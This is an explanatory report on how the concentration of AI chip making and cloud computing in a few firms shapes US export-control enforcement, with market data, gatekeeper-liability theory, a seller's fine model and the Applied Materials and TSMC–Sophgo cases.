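# How the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few companies shapes government control over access to AI

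## Who pays for, designs and makes AI chips

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. The largest models need tens of thousands of them working together in data centers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the advanced ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest American data center operators, own most of the world's AI computing power. Companies of this size are called hyperscalers.

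Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, especially to China. Officials depend on private firms to carry out these rules, because those firms make the chips, ship them and rent them out. The firms act as intermediaries between a government and the people whose access to AI computing it wants to control. For example, a foundry has to ask who a design is really for, and a cloud company has to find out who is behind an account. What each firm can do for a government depends on its place in the supply chain and its share of the market.

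### From a design to a rented chip

Engineers design AI chips with specialized software, most of it from three companies. Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design chips to sell to others. Google and Amazon design chips (TPUs and Trainium, respectively) mainly for their own data centers, and Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative. None of the American designers has a factory for these chips, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC.

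The foundry prints circuits onto silicon wafers, layer by layer. For the finest layers it needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. The finished processor works through data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so it sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Only three companies supply this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. A separate step, called advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does most of this too, using a process it calls CoWoS.

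Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered market shares for each step of this chain, nearly all of them from market trackers and analysts:

| Step | Who holds it | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three largest firms | 74% |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | 86% |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | 100% |
| Leading-edge manufacture | Taiwan, in practice TSMC | 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms | about 57% |
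| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 63% |

Akimitsu's figure for Taiwan comes from work published in 2021, before TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona, so the island's share has probably fallen since. Moving production between its own plants does not reduce TSMC's share. Nvidia's 86 percent is higher than estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, would imply. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and that its own TPUs supply roughly four-fifths of that. TPUs alone then make up about a fifth of the world total, which leaves Nvidia with less than 80 percent. The most likely explanation is that the analysts behind the 86 percent figure count sales on the open market, where Google's chips have hardly appeared.

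Packaged chips then go to server assemblers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro, which build them into machines with power supplies, cooling and network links. Epoch AI explains that these assemblers are often Nvidia's first customers, and that Nvidia books its revenue when it delivers to them, which may be weeks or months before the chips are running in a data center. The company on Nvidia's invoice is often not the company that will run the chips, which makes it harder to trace where they went.

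Many users of AI chips own few or none. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent almost all of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022 commonly used as a yardstick) and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, the largest AI cloud company that is not a hyperscaler. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google.

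### What the hyperscalers spend

Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers' capital spending, meaning their purchases of long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft report each quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 the four spent just over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for all of 2026 rose by about $80 billion between January and July and have hardly changed since.

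| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026, in January | Forecast for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Google | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | over $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210bn | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives Microsoft's quarterly figure and confirms the October forecasts for Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

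The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, judging by Fitzgerald's remark that the latest quarter's spending equaled 84 percent of that year's total. In *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, Chang (2026) likewise puts 2026 spending at nearly three times the 2024 level. For 2025, Epoch AI gives roughly $110 billion for Microsoft, $90 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta, and ranks Amazon above all three, so the four together spent at least $380 billion. Oracle, much smaller but growing fast, spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025.

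The October statements that Fitzgerald quotes all indicate higher spending in 2027, but none gives a figure. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a higher forecast from the market researcher TrendForce, of $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, but it covers nine companies, the five American hyperscalers plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

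The companies do not publish how much of this spending goes to AI. Google comes closest. It told investors that the vast majority of its third-quarter spending went into technical infrastructure to support AI, about 65 percent of it for servers and networking equipment and 35 percent for data centers. Amazon's share is the hardest to estimate because the company also builds warehouses. By Fitzgerald's figures, its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion, or 65 percent, and some of that will have gone to ordinary cloud services. Epoch AI estimated from Nvidia's sales that purchases from Nvidia made up about 30 percent of capital spending at Microsoft and Meta in 2024. That is a minimum for AI's share at those two companies, since chips also need buildings and electricity.

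The $720–740 billion in capital spending does not include all of the four companies' spending on AI. Meta, for example, owns only a fifth of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. The five hyperscalers have committed over $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy, more than $1 trillion of it from Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The cash that the four largest have left after capital spending fell by 70 percent in a year, to about $62 billion, so they need customers for what they are building.

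### Who owns the computing power

Spending shows only roughly who owns the chips, and ownership matters more for enforcement. Epoch AI's estimate, the best public one, is that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024.

Nobody publishes a register of chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from sales. It works out how many chips each designer sold, mainly from the designer's revenue and reports of average prices, and then divides them among owners. It assigns all of Google's and Amazon's own chips to the company that designed them. For Nvidia's chips, it uses the company's repeated statements to investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, along with financial analysts' estimates of how that half divides. Bloomberg's analysts and the research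 firm Omdia, for example, put Microsoft at around 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data center products were about 88 percent of that revenue, and 19 divided by 0.88 gives Microsoft a little over 21 percent of data center sales. Epoch AI then adjusts for the discount of 5 to 10 percent that hyperscalers get, which means they receive 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than they would at the average price. It also checks the result against each company's capital spending.

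Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI runs the whole calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges and reports the median.

About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Meta's share at about a tenth of the total. CoreWeave had about 850,000 (roughly 4 percent), and xAI, the developer now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 (roughly 3 percent).

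This estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. The analysts' estimates of Nvidia's customers date mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and Epoch AI had to extrapolate them over a year in which Nvidia's shipments of computing power almost tripled. Computing power is measured by the chips' theoretical top speed, not by the useful work they do. The count also includes chips that were sold but not yet running, perhaps a fifth of the total or more. It tracks only ownership, so a chip that Anthropic rents from Amazon counts as Amazon's. That is a strength for this report, since Amazon is the party that can switch the chip off. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but these are few.

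Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its comparison because the data were not yet final. The hyperscalers' share may not have kept rising. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers. Anthropic was also planning to buy a large number of TPUs outright in 2026, and those would no longer count as Google's.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies hold just over 5 percent of the world total, less than any one of the four largest hyperscalers, and that their share is falling. This estimate covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that reached Chinese buyers through official channels. It excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Including those would raise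 the Chinese share to between 7 and 13 percent but change the worldwide distribution only slightly.

### Two ways to measure concentration

Antitrust authorities have a standard yardstick for how concentrated a market is, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 on the index, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. The US agencies have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023, when they lowered the threshold from 2,500. TSMC's 90 percent share of advanced packaging contributes 90² = 8,100, and the rest of that market could add at most 10² = 100, if a single rival held all of it.

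Akimitsu reports a concentration index of 8,100 for packaging and 1,410 for the cloud. The cloud figure counts only the three largest providers. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon 29 percent, Microsoft 20 and Google 13 in the third quarter of 2025, and the squares of those shares add up to 1,410. Akimitsu leaves small firms out by design and calls the results lower bounds. If the rest of the market consisted of firms with about 4 percent each, the true cloud index would be about 1,560, still below the threshold.

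More recent market shares raise the index somewhat. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports 67 percent for the three leaders, and *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) puts Microsoft at 20 percent, which leaves 47 percent for Amazon and Google. The index would be about 1,500 if they split that evenly and about 1,650 if they split it 32 to 15. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in the third quarter Google's share was three points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's three points lower, and that Anthropic and SpaceX joined the ten largest providers. To an antitrust authority, this looks like a moderately concentrated market with lively competition.

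Synergy's figure differs from the 71 percent of AI computing power owned by five companies partly because the two numbers measure different things. Synergy counts revenue from all cloud services, including storage and databases that need no AI chips. It leaves out the chips that Google uses for its own products, and it leaves out Meta, which had no cloud business at the start of 2026. Akimitsu openly labels cloud revenue a stand-in for installed computing capacity.

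The larger reason is that the index squares each company's share, which gives great weight to one dominant firm and little to several big ones. Google owns about 25 percent of AI computing power, Meta about 10 percent, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together about 36 percent. Given that Google is the largest owner and Oracle the smallest of the five, these companies would contribute between about 1,150 and 1,500 points to an index of ownership, depending on how the last three divide their share. Five equal firms with the same combined 71 percent would contribute about 1,010. This weighting is sensible if the worry is high prices, because a customer who dislikes Amazon's price can go to Microsoft.

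If a law forbids both Amazon and Microsoft to serve a customer, that customer gains nothing by switching between them. Enforcement therefore depends on how large a share of the world's chips belongs to the firms a rule binds, and how many firms that takes, rather than on whether those firms compete. Five companies own 71 percent, and adding CoreWeave and xAI brings the share to about 78 percent. But a forbidden customer needs only one willing seller, and the remaining fifth or so belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and other buyers around the world. Epoch AI judges that most smuggled chips seem to pass through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies.

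Further up the supply chain, both measures lead to the same conclusion. Packaging and extreme ultraviolet machines are chokepoints, steps that buyers cannot avoid, so whoever controls one can deny access. Akimitsu argues that the threat is a refusal to sell, more than a higher price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, has a θ close to zero. China refines about 99 percent of the world's supply and could double the price with little effect on chip buyers, but if it refuses to sell, those chips may be impossible to make. China began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, which shows that Washington does not control all of the chokepoints.

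### How US law covers a chip made in Taiwan

The US government can deny access by refusing an export license, which is permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled items. A company that wants to export one has to check the destination, the recipient and the intended use, since a forbidden use can trigger a license requirement even when the destination does not (BIS calls this an end-use control). If the company needs a license, it applies to BIS, which consults other departments and then grants the license, with or without conditions, or refuses it. In the most sensitive cases, officials must start from a presumption of denial.

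The main test for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's TPP.

Most AI chips never enter an American port before their first sale, so controls that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Every leading-edge foundry relies on American manufacturing tools, from companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so practically every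 advanced chip meets this condition. A second condition concerns the buyer. BIS used a version of the rule against Huawei in 2020, and in October 2022 it wrote one for advanced computing chips bound for China. A year later it extended that version to more countries and to companies headquartered in some of them. If a chip meets both conditions, the seller needs a license from BIS even when the designer, the factory and the customer are all outside the United States.

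The rule changes little for Nvidia, an American company that BIS can fine at home. It matters most when a foreign company brings its own design to TSMC. The United States cannot inspect a Taiwanese factory at will, but it can deny American tools, spare parts and service to a foundry that breaks the rule. The foundry could not keep its most advanced lines running for long without them, so TSMC has strong reason to obey. To do so, it has to know who it is making a chip for, and a customer can hide its identity by ordering through another company.

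## Why a few firms are easy to enlist and hard to command

When the United States relies on TSMC to find out who is behind an order, it makes one company answerable for another company's violation. Governments use private firms this way in many fields, requiring banks to look out for money laundering, for example, and airlines to check who is boarding. AI chips are unusual because so few firms matter to their supply. A government can supervise a handful of firms closely, and a forbidden buyer has few other suppliers. But the government also has few alternatives to these firms, which limits how hard it can push them.

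### When to make a third party liable

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as penalties on private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, a fraud will usually fail if an accountant refuses to approve the false accounts. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for using these penalties. First, the misconduct must be serious and hard to deter by punishing the wrongdoer directly. Second, private firms must have too little incentive to stop it themselves. Third, they must be able and willing to stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather deal with someone else. Fourth, legal rules must be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent customers, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower or harder.

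Chip smuggling meets the first two conditions. A buyer in China is usually out of reach of American courts, and the seller makes money on the sale. Whether it meets the other two depends on the step in the supply chain. TSMC can stop a forbidden design because no comparable foundry will make it. If a server reseller refuses an order, the buyer may just go to another reseller. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) later wrote that when misconduct is deliberate, gatekeeping depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can get around the honest gatekeepers.

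Gatekeepers can do different jobs. In Kraakman's terms, a bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test, a chaperone watches a client closely over a long relationship, and a whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities. A chip seller that checks a buyer's name against a government list is a bouncer, while a foundry that spends months preparing a customer's design for production could be a chaperone.

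The weak point of relying on gatekeepers is their own interest. Tuch (2017) notes in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor, and may work harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. Checks can also be missed when a transaction has several gatekeepers. An AI chip may pass from a designer to an assembler, a distributor and a cloud company, and each can assume that another has checked the buyer.

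Monitoring for misconduct can even hurt a firm. It prevents some misconduct but also produces evidence that others can use against the firm, a problem that the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen identified and Kraakman's 1998 survey describes. A seller may therefore prefer to ask few questions. US export rules try to remove the advantage of not knowing by treating conscious disregard of the facts as knowledge.

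One remedy, proposed by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, would require gatekeepers to report suspicions to a regulator and protect them from liability if they do. Tuch supports it but points out that narrow protection would make the duty to report just one more burden, while broad protection would give a gatekeeper little reason to keep checking once it has filed its report.

### Denial and information

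Kraakman assumes that the government has power over the gatekeeper. In international trade, that power depends on where the gatekeeper is and what it needs. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global economic networks tend to develop a few central points through which most activity passes. A state that controls such a point can deny adversaries access or gather information from whatever passes through. Akimitsu summarizes these as the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect.

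Governments have used SWIFT, a Belgium-based network that carries payment instructions between banks, both to gather information and to cut off access. After the attacks of September 2001, American investigators obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a network this way only if it has effective jurisdiction over the central points and suitable institutions and norms at home. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington jurisdiction over TSMC, at least in law. The institutional condition is harder to meet for AI chips. BIS can write a license requirement in weeks, but enforcing it takes people who can tell whether a buyer in Malaysia is real.

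Denying a customer access can also conflict with gathering information about them. A cloud company that closes a suspicious account stops the customer from using its machines, but it can no longer see what the customer does next. A government that wants to trace a smuggling network may prefer to leave the account open for a while.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The actor need not be a state. A company with a central position can also use it to bargain, including with its own government.

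### What a cloud company can see and do

A chip seller loses most of its control at delivery, but a cloud company keeps the chip, so it can observe the customer for months and switch off access in minutes. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that this makes computing providers a more precise tool than export controls on chips. They propose that providers act as securers, protecting AI models from theft; as record keepers, storing information on who used how much computing power; as verifiers, checking customers' identities and their claims about their work; and as enforcers, limiting or cutting off access for customers who break the rules.

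How well a provider can do these jobs depends on what it can see. Heim and colleagues studied privacy policies and interviewed companies to find out:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Electricity use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably with a loss of speed |
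| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | Partly, probably with a loss of speed |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | Already hidden by design |

Billing data are enough to set an upper limit on what a customer could have done. At an H100's speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a customer who rents 10,000 of them for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) can perform at most

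10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the 10²⁵ floating-point operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses this threshold. The provider would know that the customer could have trained one large model, but not whether it had trained several small ones instead.

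A provider can use patterns in electricity use and network traffic to tell training from other work. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They caution that the researchers behind the classifiers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

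Providers can easily close an account, and routinely do, but they cannot currently cut off one particular model unless they can see the customer's code or data. A provider also does not see what its customer rents elsewhere. A customer can therefore split a large job among several providers, as money launderers split a large deposit, and only shared records would reveal the total.

The scheme is weakest where the provider and the AI developer are the same company. Google, for example, uses many of its chips for its own models. Heim and colleagues say the rules should cover such internal use, but the company would then be keeping records on itself, and the regulator would lose the independent source of records that made the scheme attractive.

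### A seller's arithmetic

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how a company might weigh a doubtful order. The order is worth V, and the seller keeps a share m of it as profit. The buyer is prohibited with probability q. If the buyer is prohibited, the government detects and punishes the sale with probability p. The fine is 2V, the usual civil maximum under US export law. The seller earns mV by accepting the order and expects to lose pq × 2V in fines, so it gains by serving the buyer when

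m > 2pq.

The most doubt the seller will tolerate is therefore q = m / 2p. Suppose a chip designer makes 70 percent on each sale and a server reseller makes 5 percent:

| Chance of punishment (p) | Doubt the designer tolerates | Doubt the reseller tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 5% |
| 20% | any | 12.5% |

The designer tolerates far more doubt about a buyer because it needs fewer sales to recover the same fine. At a 5 percent margin, the reseller needs the profit from 40 similar orders to pay one fine, while the designer needs the profit from three. When p is below m/2, which is 35 percent for the designer, the expected fine is smaller than the profit even if the seller knows the buyer is prohibited.

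This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's judgment that most smuggled chips pass through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, which have thinner margins than Nvidia. But those firms may not face the same chance of punishment, p. If a foreign reseller puts p at 2 percent, it too will tolerate any amount of doubt. Smuggled chips can also sell at a premium, which raises the margin, m, and a small company can close before it pays a penalty. Kraakman's 1998 survey makes the general point that liability gives too little incentive to parties without the assets to pay. Under the model, a thin-margin firm will be cautious only if it expects to be caught and has something to lose.

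Order size starts to matter once the seller can pay to check a customer. Suppose the reseller faces p = 50 percent and a new customer has a 10 percent chance (q) of being prohibited. Without a check, the reseller will refuse, because the expected fine, 2pq, is 10 percent of the order and its margin is 5 percent. A thorough check costs $50,000 for each customer who passes and lowers the chance to 1 percent. The reseller then keeps 5 − 1 = 4 percent of the order after expected fines, so the check pays for itself only on orders above $50,000 / 0.04 = $1.25 million. The reseller refuses smaller orders, even though the customer is 90 percent likely to be lawful. The law makes small orders even less attractive, because the maximum fine is twice the transaction or $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation), whichever is greater. On a $50,000 order, the maximum fine is at least six times the price.

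The designer has different reasons for checking. If p is below 35 percent, the designer profits on average from prohibited customers too, so fines give it no reason to pay for a check that would identify them.

Banks call it de-risking when they refuse whole groups of customers to avoid risk. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang explains why competition can make it worse. If one bank screens customers more strictly than its rivals, money launderers move to the rivals, which then have to become stricter too. All the banks spend more than is useful to society, and none gains an advantage. Some leave the market, and Huang gives the example of banks that withdrew from Caribbean countries instead of staying for a larger share. The customers they drop are often people who already had little access to banking, and neither the bank nor the regulator bears the consequences of the resulting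 poverty.

Huang's argument is theoretical, and the Caribbean example does not show how many lawful customers lost their accounts. The mechanism should also apply to cloud companies, except that the doubtful customers a strict hyperscaler turns away, lawful or not, go to smaller cloud companies that may check less. If those companies checked as strictly, they would protect the export rules but leave more lawful customers without a provider.

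### The Applied Materials penalty

In February 2026 BIS imposed the maximum penalty on the American toolmaker Applied Materials: $252 million, twice the value of the roughly $126 million of equipment that the company had shipped illegally (BIS, 2026). It was the second-largest penalty in the agency's history.

The equipment was for ion implanters, machines that shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The buyer was SMIC, China's leading foundry, which had bought 180 of Applied Materials' tools for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company expected restrictions and began planning a second route in spring 2020. It would partly build the machines in Massachusetts, then ship them with the remaining parts to its Korean subsidiary, which would finish and test them.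 In September, BIS notified the company that it needed a license to export to SMIC. The next day, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. In December, BIS added SMIC to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties to which exports require a license.

Applied Materials sought licenses to ship directly, but it sped up the Korean route at the same time because it feared losing business to foreign competitors if BIS delayed or refused the licenses. BIS counted 56 violations, including two attempted ones, between November 2020 and July 2022.

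Here the seller knew who the buyer was, but there was doubt about the law, and q can represent that doubt too. Applied Materials (2026) attributes the shipments to a misunderstanding of how the rules applied. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) explains that the company relied on a test from customs law that treats a product as foreign if enough of the work on it is done abroad. The company measured that work largely by hours of labor in Korea. The test is not in the export rules, and BIS rejected it.

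At an assumed margin of 45 percent, Applied Materials would have earned about $57 million on the equipment, less than a quarter of the fine. Under the model, the shipments made sense only if the company thought the chance that it was in the wrong and would be punished was below 22.5 percent. A company with a legal theory and a large customer to keep could plausibly believe this. The fine came almost four years after the last violation and equaled about 1 percent of the company's revenue for 2022.

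A seller also can't assume that it will face the maximum fine. In 2024 GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, paid a $500,000 fine for shipping $17.1 million of wafers to a SMIC affiliate, according to Supply Chain Dive. That is about 3 percent of the wafers' value, compared with the 200 percent assumed in the model. A seller expecting a fine of that size would gain from any order with a margin above 3 percent.

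### Threats larger than a fine

Governments can take away more than money. BIS can deny a company its export privileges, and officials can delay its licenses or give a contract to a competitor. Call this further loss L. The seller now gains by serving the buyer when

m > pq(2 + L/V).

For the chip designer with a $100 million order and p at 50 percent, an L of $1 billion lowers the doubt it will tolerate from 70 percent to about 12 percent, provided it believes the threat. If it thinks the government would carry out the threat only one time in ten, the expected value of L is $100 million, and the designer will tolerate 47 percent doubt.

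Large suppliers have good reason to doubt such threats. If Washington cut TSMC off from American tools, it would also cut off the chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon need. If it barred Nvidia from exporting, it would damage a company whose products it wants other countries to buy. The government would bear part of L itself in these cases, but almost none of it if it ruined a small reseller, so its most severe threat is most believable against the least important firms. A lesser punishment can work better on a large firm. For example, officials can delay licenses repeatedly with little trouble to themselves.

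The Applied Materials settlement includes an L of this kind. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) reports a three-year denial of export privileges, which BIS suspended but can activate if the company fails to pay or to complete its audits. About 90 percent of Applied Materials' revenue came from abroad, or about $23 billion a year on 2022 figures. That is more than 90 times the fine, though a denial order might not stop all of it. The order would also have deprived TSMC and the memory makers of tools and service. The suspension fits the argument about dependence but is weak evidence for it, because BIS often suspends denial orders in settlements with less important companies too.

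The model omits much, including criminal penalties and the personal interests of people inside a firm. Willful violations carry prison terms of up to 20 years, so a manager who knows that a buyer is prohibited has far more to fear than the model accounts for. The Justice Department investigated Applied Materials and closed the case without action. Within a firm, a salesperson may earn a commission on a sale that endangers the company, and a compliance officer may refuse a good customer to protect their own career.

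The model also assumes that a seller who refuses an order loses the profit on it. When demand exceeds supply, the seller can offer the same chips to someone else and loses only the difference in price. Obeying a prohibition becomes expensive when the seller has spare stock, or when a refusal drives a large market to a competitor for good. The model also counts only the seller's gains and losses. The harm from a prohibited sale may have little to do with V, and a fine based on the price does not account for that harm.

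### Is concentration worth keeping?

If control depends on having few suppliers, a government might want their number to stay small. According to Akimitsu's summary, Sastry and co-authors (2024) call computing power uniquely governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has an extremely concentrated supply chain. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, officials can keep chips from a buyer, and anyone can count them. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree.

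Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes the strongest case for treating this concentration as an asset. Governments may one day decide they must halt or slow the development of dangerous AI. They could then ban training above a set amount of computing power, but only if they knew where the chips were. As long as a few plants make nearly all the advanced chips, officials can follow each new one from the factory to a monitored data center, which Barnett thinks is much easier than finding chips that have already been sold.

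Developers also need less computing power each year to reach a given level of AI ability (Barnett cites estimates of 3 to 60 times less), so a stock of untracked chips that is harmless today may not stay harmless. According to Ansari, chips that could meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, and the concentration of chipmaking may not last much longer than that.

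The internet is a precedent. Zittrain describes how American courts and lawmakers could regulate it lightly because a few intermediaries carried, hosted or indexed most material. Newer file-sharing software then worked without a central service, so there was often nobody to sue or shut down.

Zingales (2017), in Akimitsu's summary, argues that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to gain political power, which it can use to protect its market position. Vipra and Myers West (2023) describe the supply chain for AI computing as profoundly monopolized at key points. Together, these arguments imply that a government that preserves concentration to keep control also strengthens the companies best able to resist it. The government relies on these companies for information about the market and cannot easily punish them.

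Governments can add to large firms' power by enlisting them. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, sees making large firms police others as promising for understaffed regulators, but warns of "unaccountable authority" if the rules are badly designed. If Amazon cuts off a customer, the customer may have only a contract to rely on, whereas a customer can usually appeal a cutoff by a court or agency.

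Barnett's paper also lists the influence of AI companies as a threat to restraint. It classes that influence as reversible, and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. On that view, a government should tolerate powerful companies for now and deal with them later. Zingales's argument gives reason to doubt that it could, because a company that has gained political power can use it to stop the government from reining it in.

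The dispute arises partly because people have different companies in mind. TSMC and ASML hold the strongest chokepoints, but they are foreign and have less influence in Washington than Nvidia or the hyperscalers. Akimitsu notes that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated steps, because they are in foreign or state hands. The hyperscalers are a weaker chokepoint, since a customer they are barred from serving can try a smaller cloud company. A government could therefore accept more competition among cloud companies while trying to keep chipmaking concentrated, though it would then have more cloud companies to supervise.

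## TSMC and the chips that reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to it. But in 2023 and 2024 TSMC made nearly three million dies (individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that probably ended up in Huawei's AI processors. The orders came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The breach happened at one of the steps in the supply chain where the United States should have the most control.

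### From Sophgo's orders to Huawei's processor

TSMC needed a US license to make chips for Huawei and, separately, to make AI chips above the performance threshold for any customer in China. If Sophgo was ordering for Huawei, it had to hide both who would get the dies and how powerful the finished processor would be. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to BIS that Sophgo was Huawei's front company and had ordered the dies as if they were for its own products.

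In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. According to press reports at the time, TechInsights told TSMC, and TSMC told the Commerce Department. The die matched the one TSMC was making for Sophgo, so TSMC suspended shipments to that company. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

A Reuters report carried by Claims Journal describes the government's response. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips suitable for AI that were made with its 7-nanometer or more advanced processes. (Smaller numbers of nanometers denote newer processes, which fit more transistors into the same area.) In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

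The estimate of nearly three million dies comes from Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND, who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*. Moolenaar, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million. The two figures are consistent, since at roughly $10,000 per 7-nanometer wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. Three million dies would then mean 60 good ones per wafer, which is plausible for a die this large. But both figures are outside estimates, and neither TSMC nor BIS has published a count. Huawei's later processor, the 910C, uses two dies, so three million would make at most 1.5 million of them.

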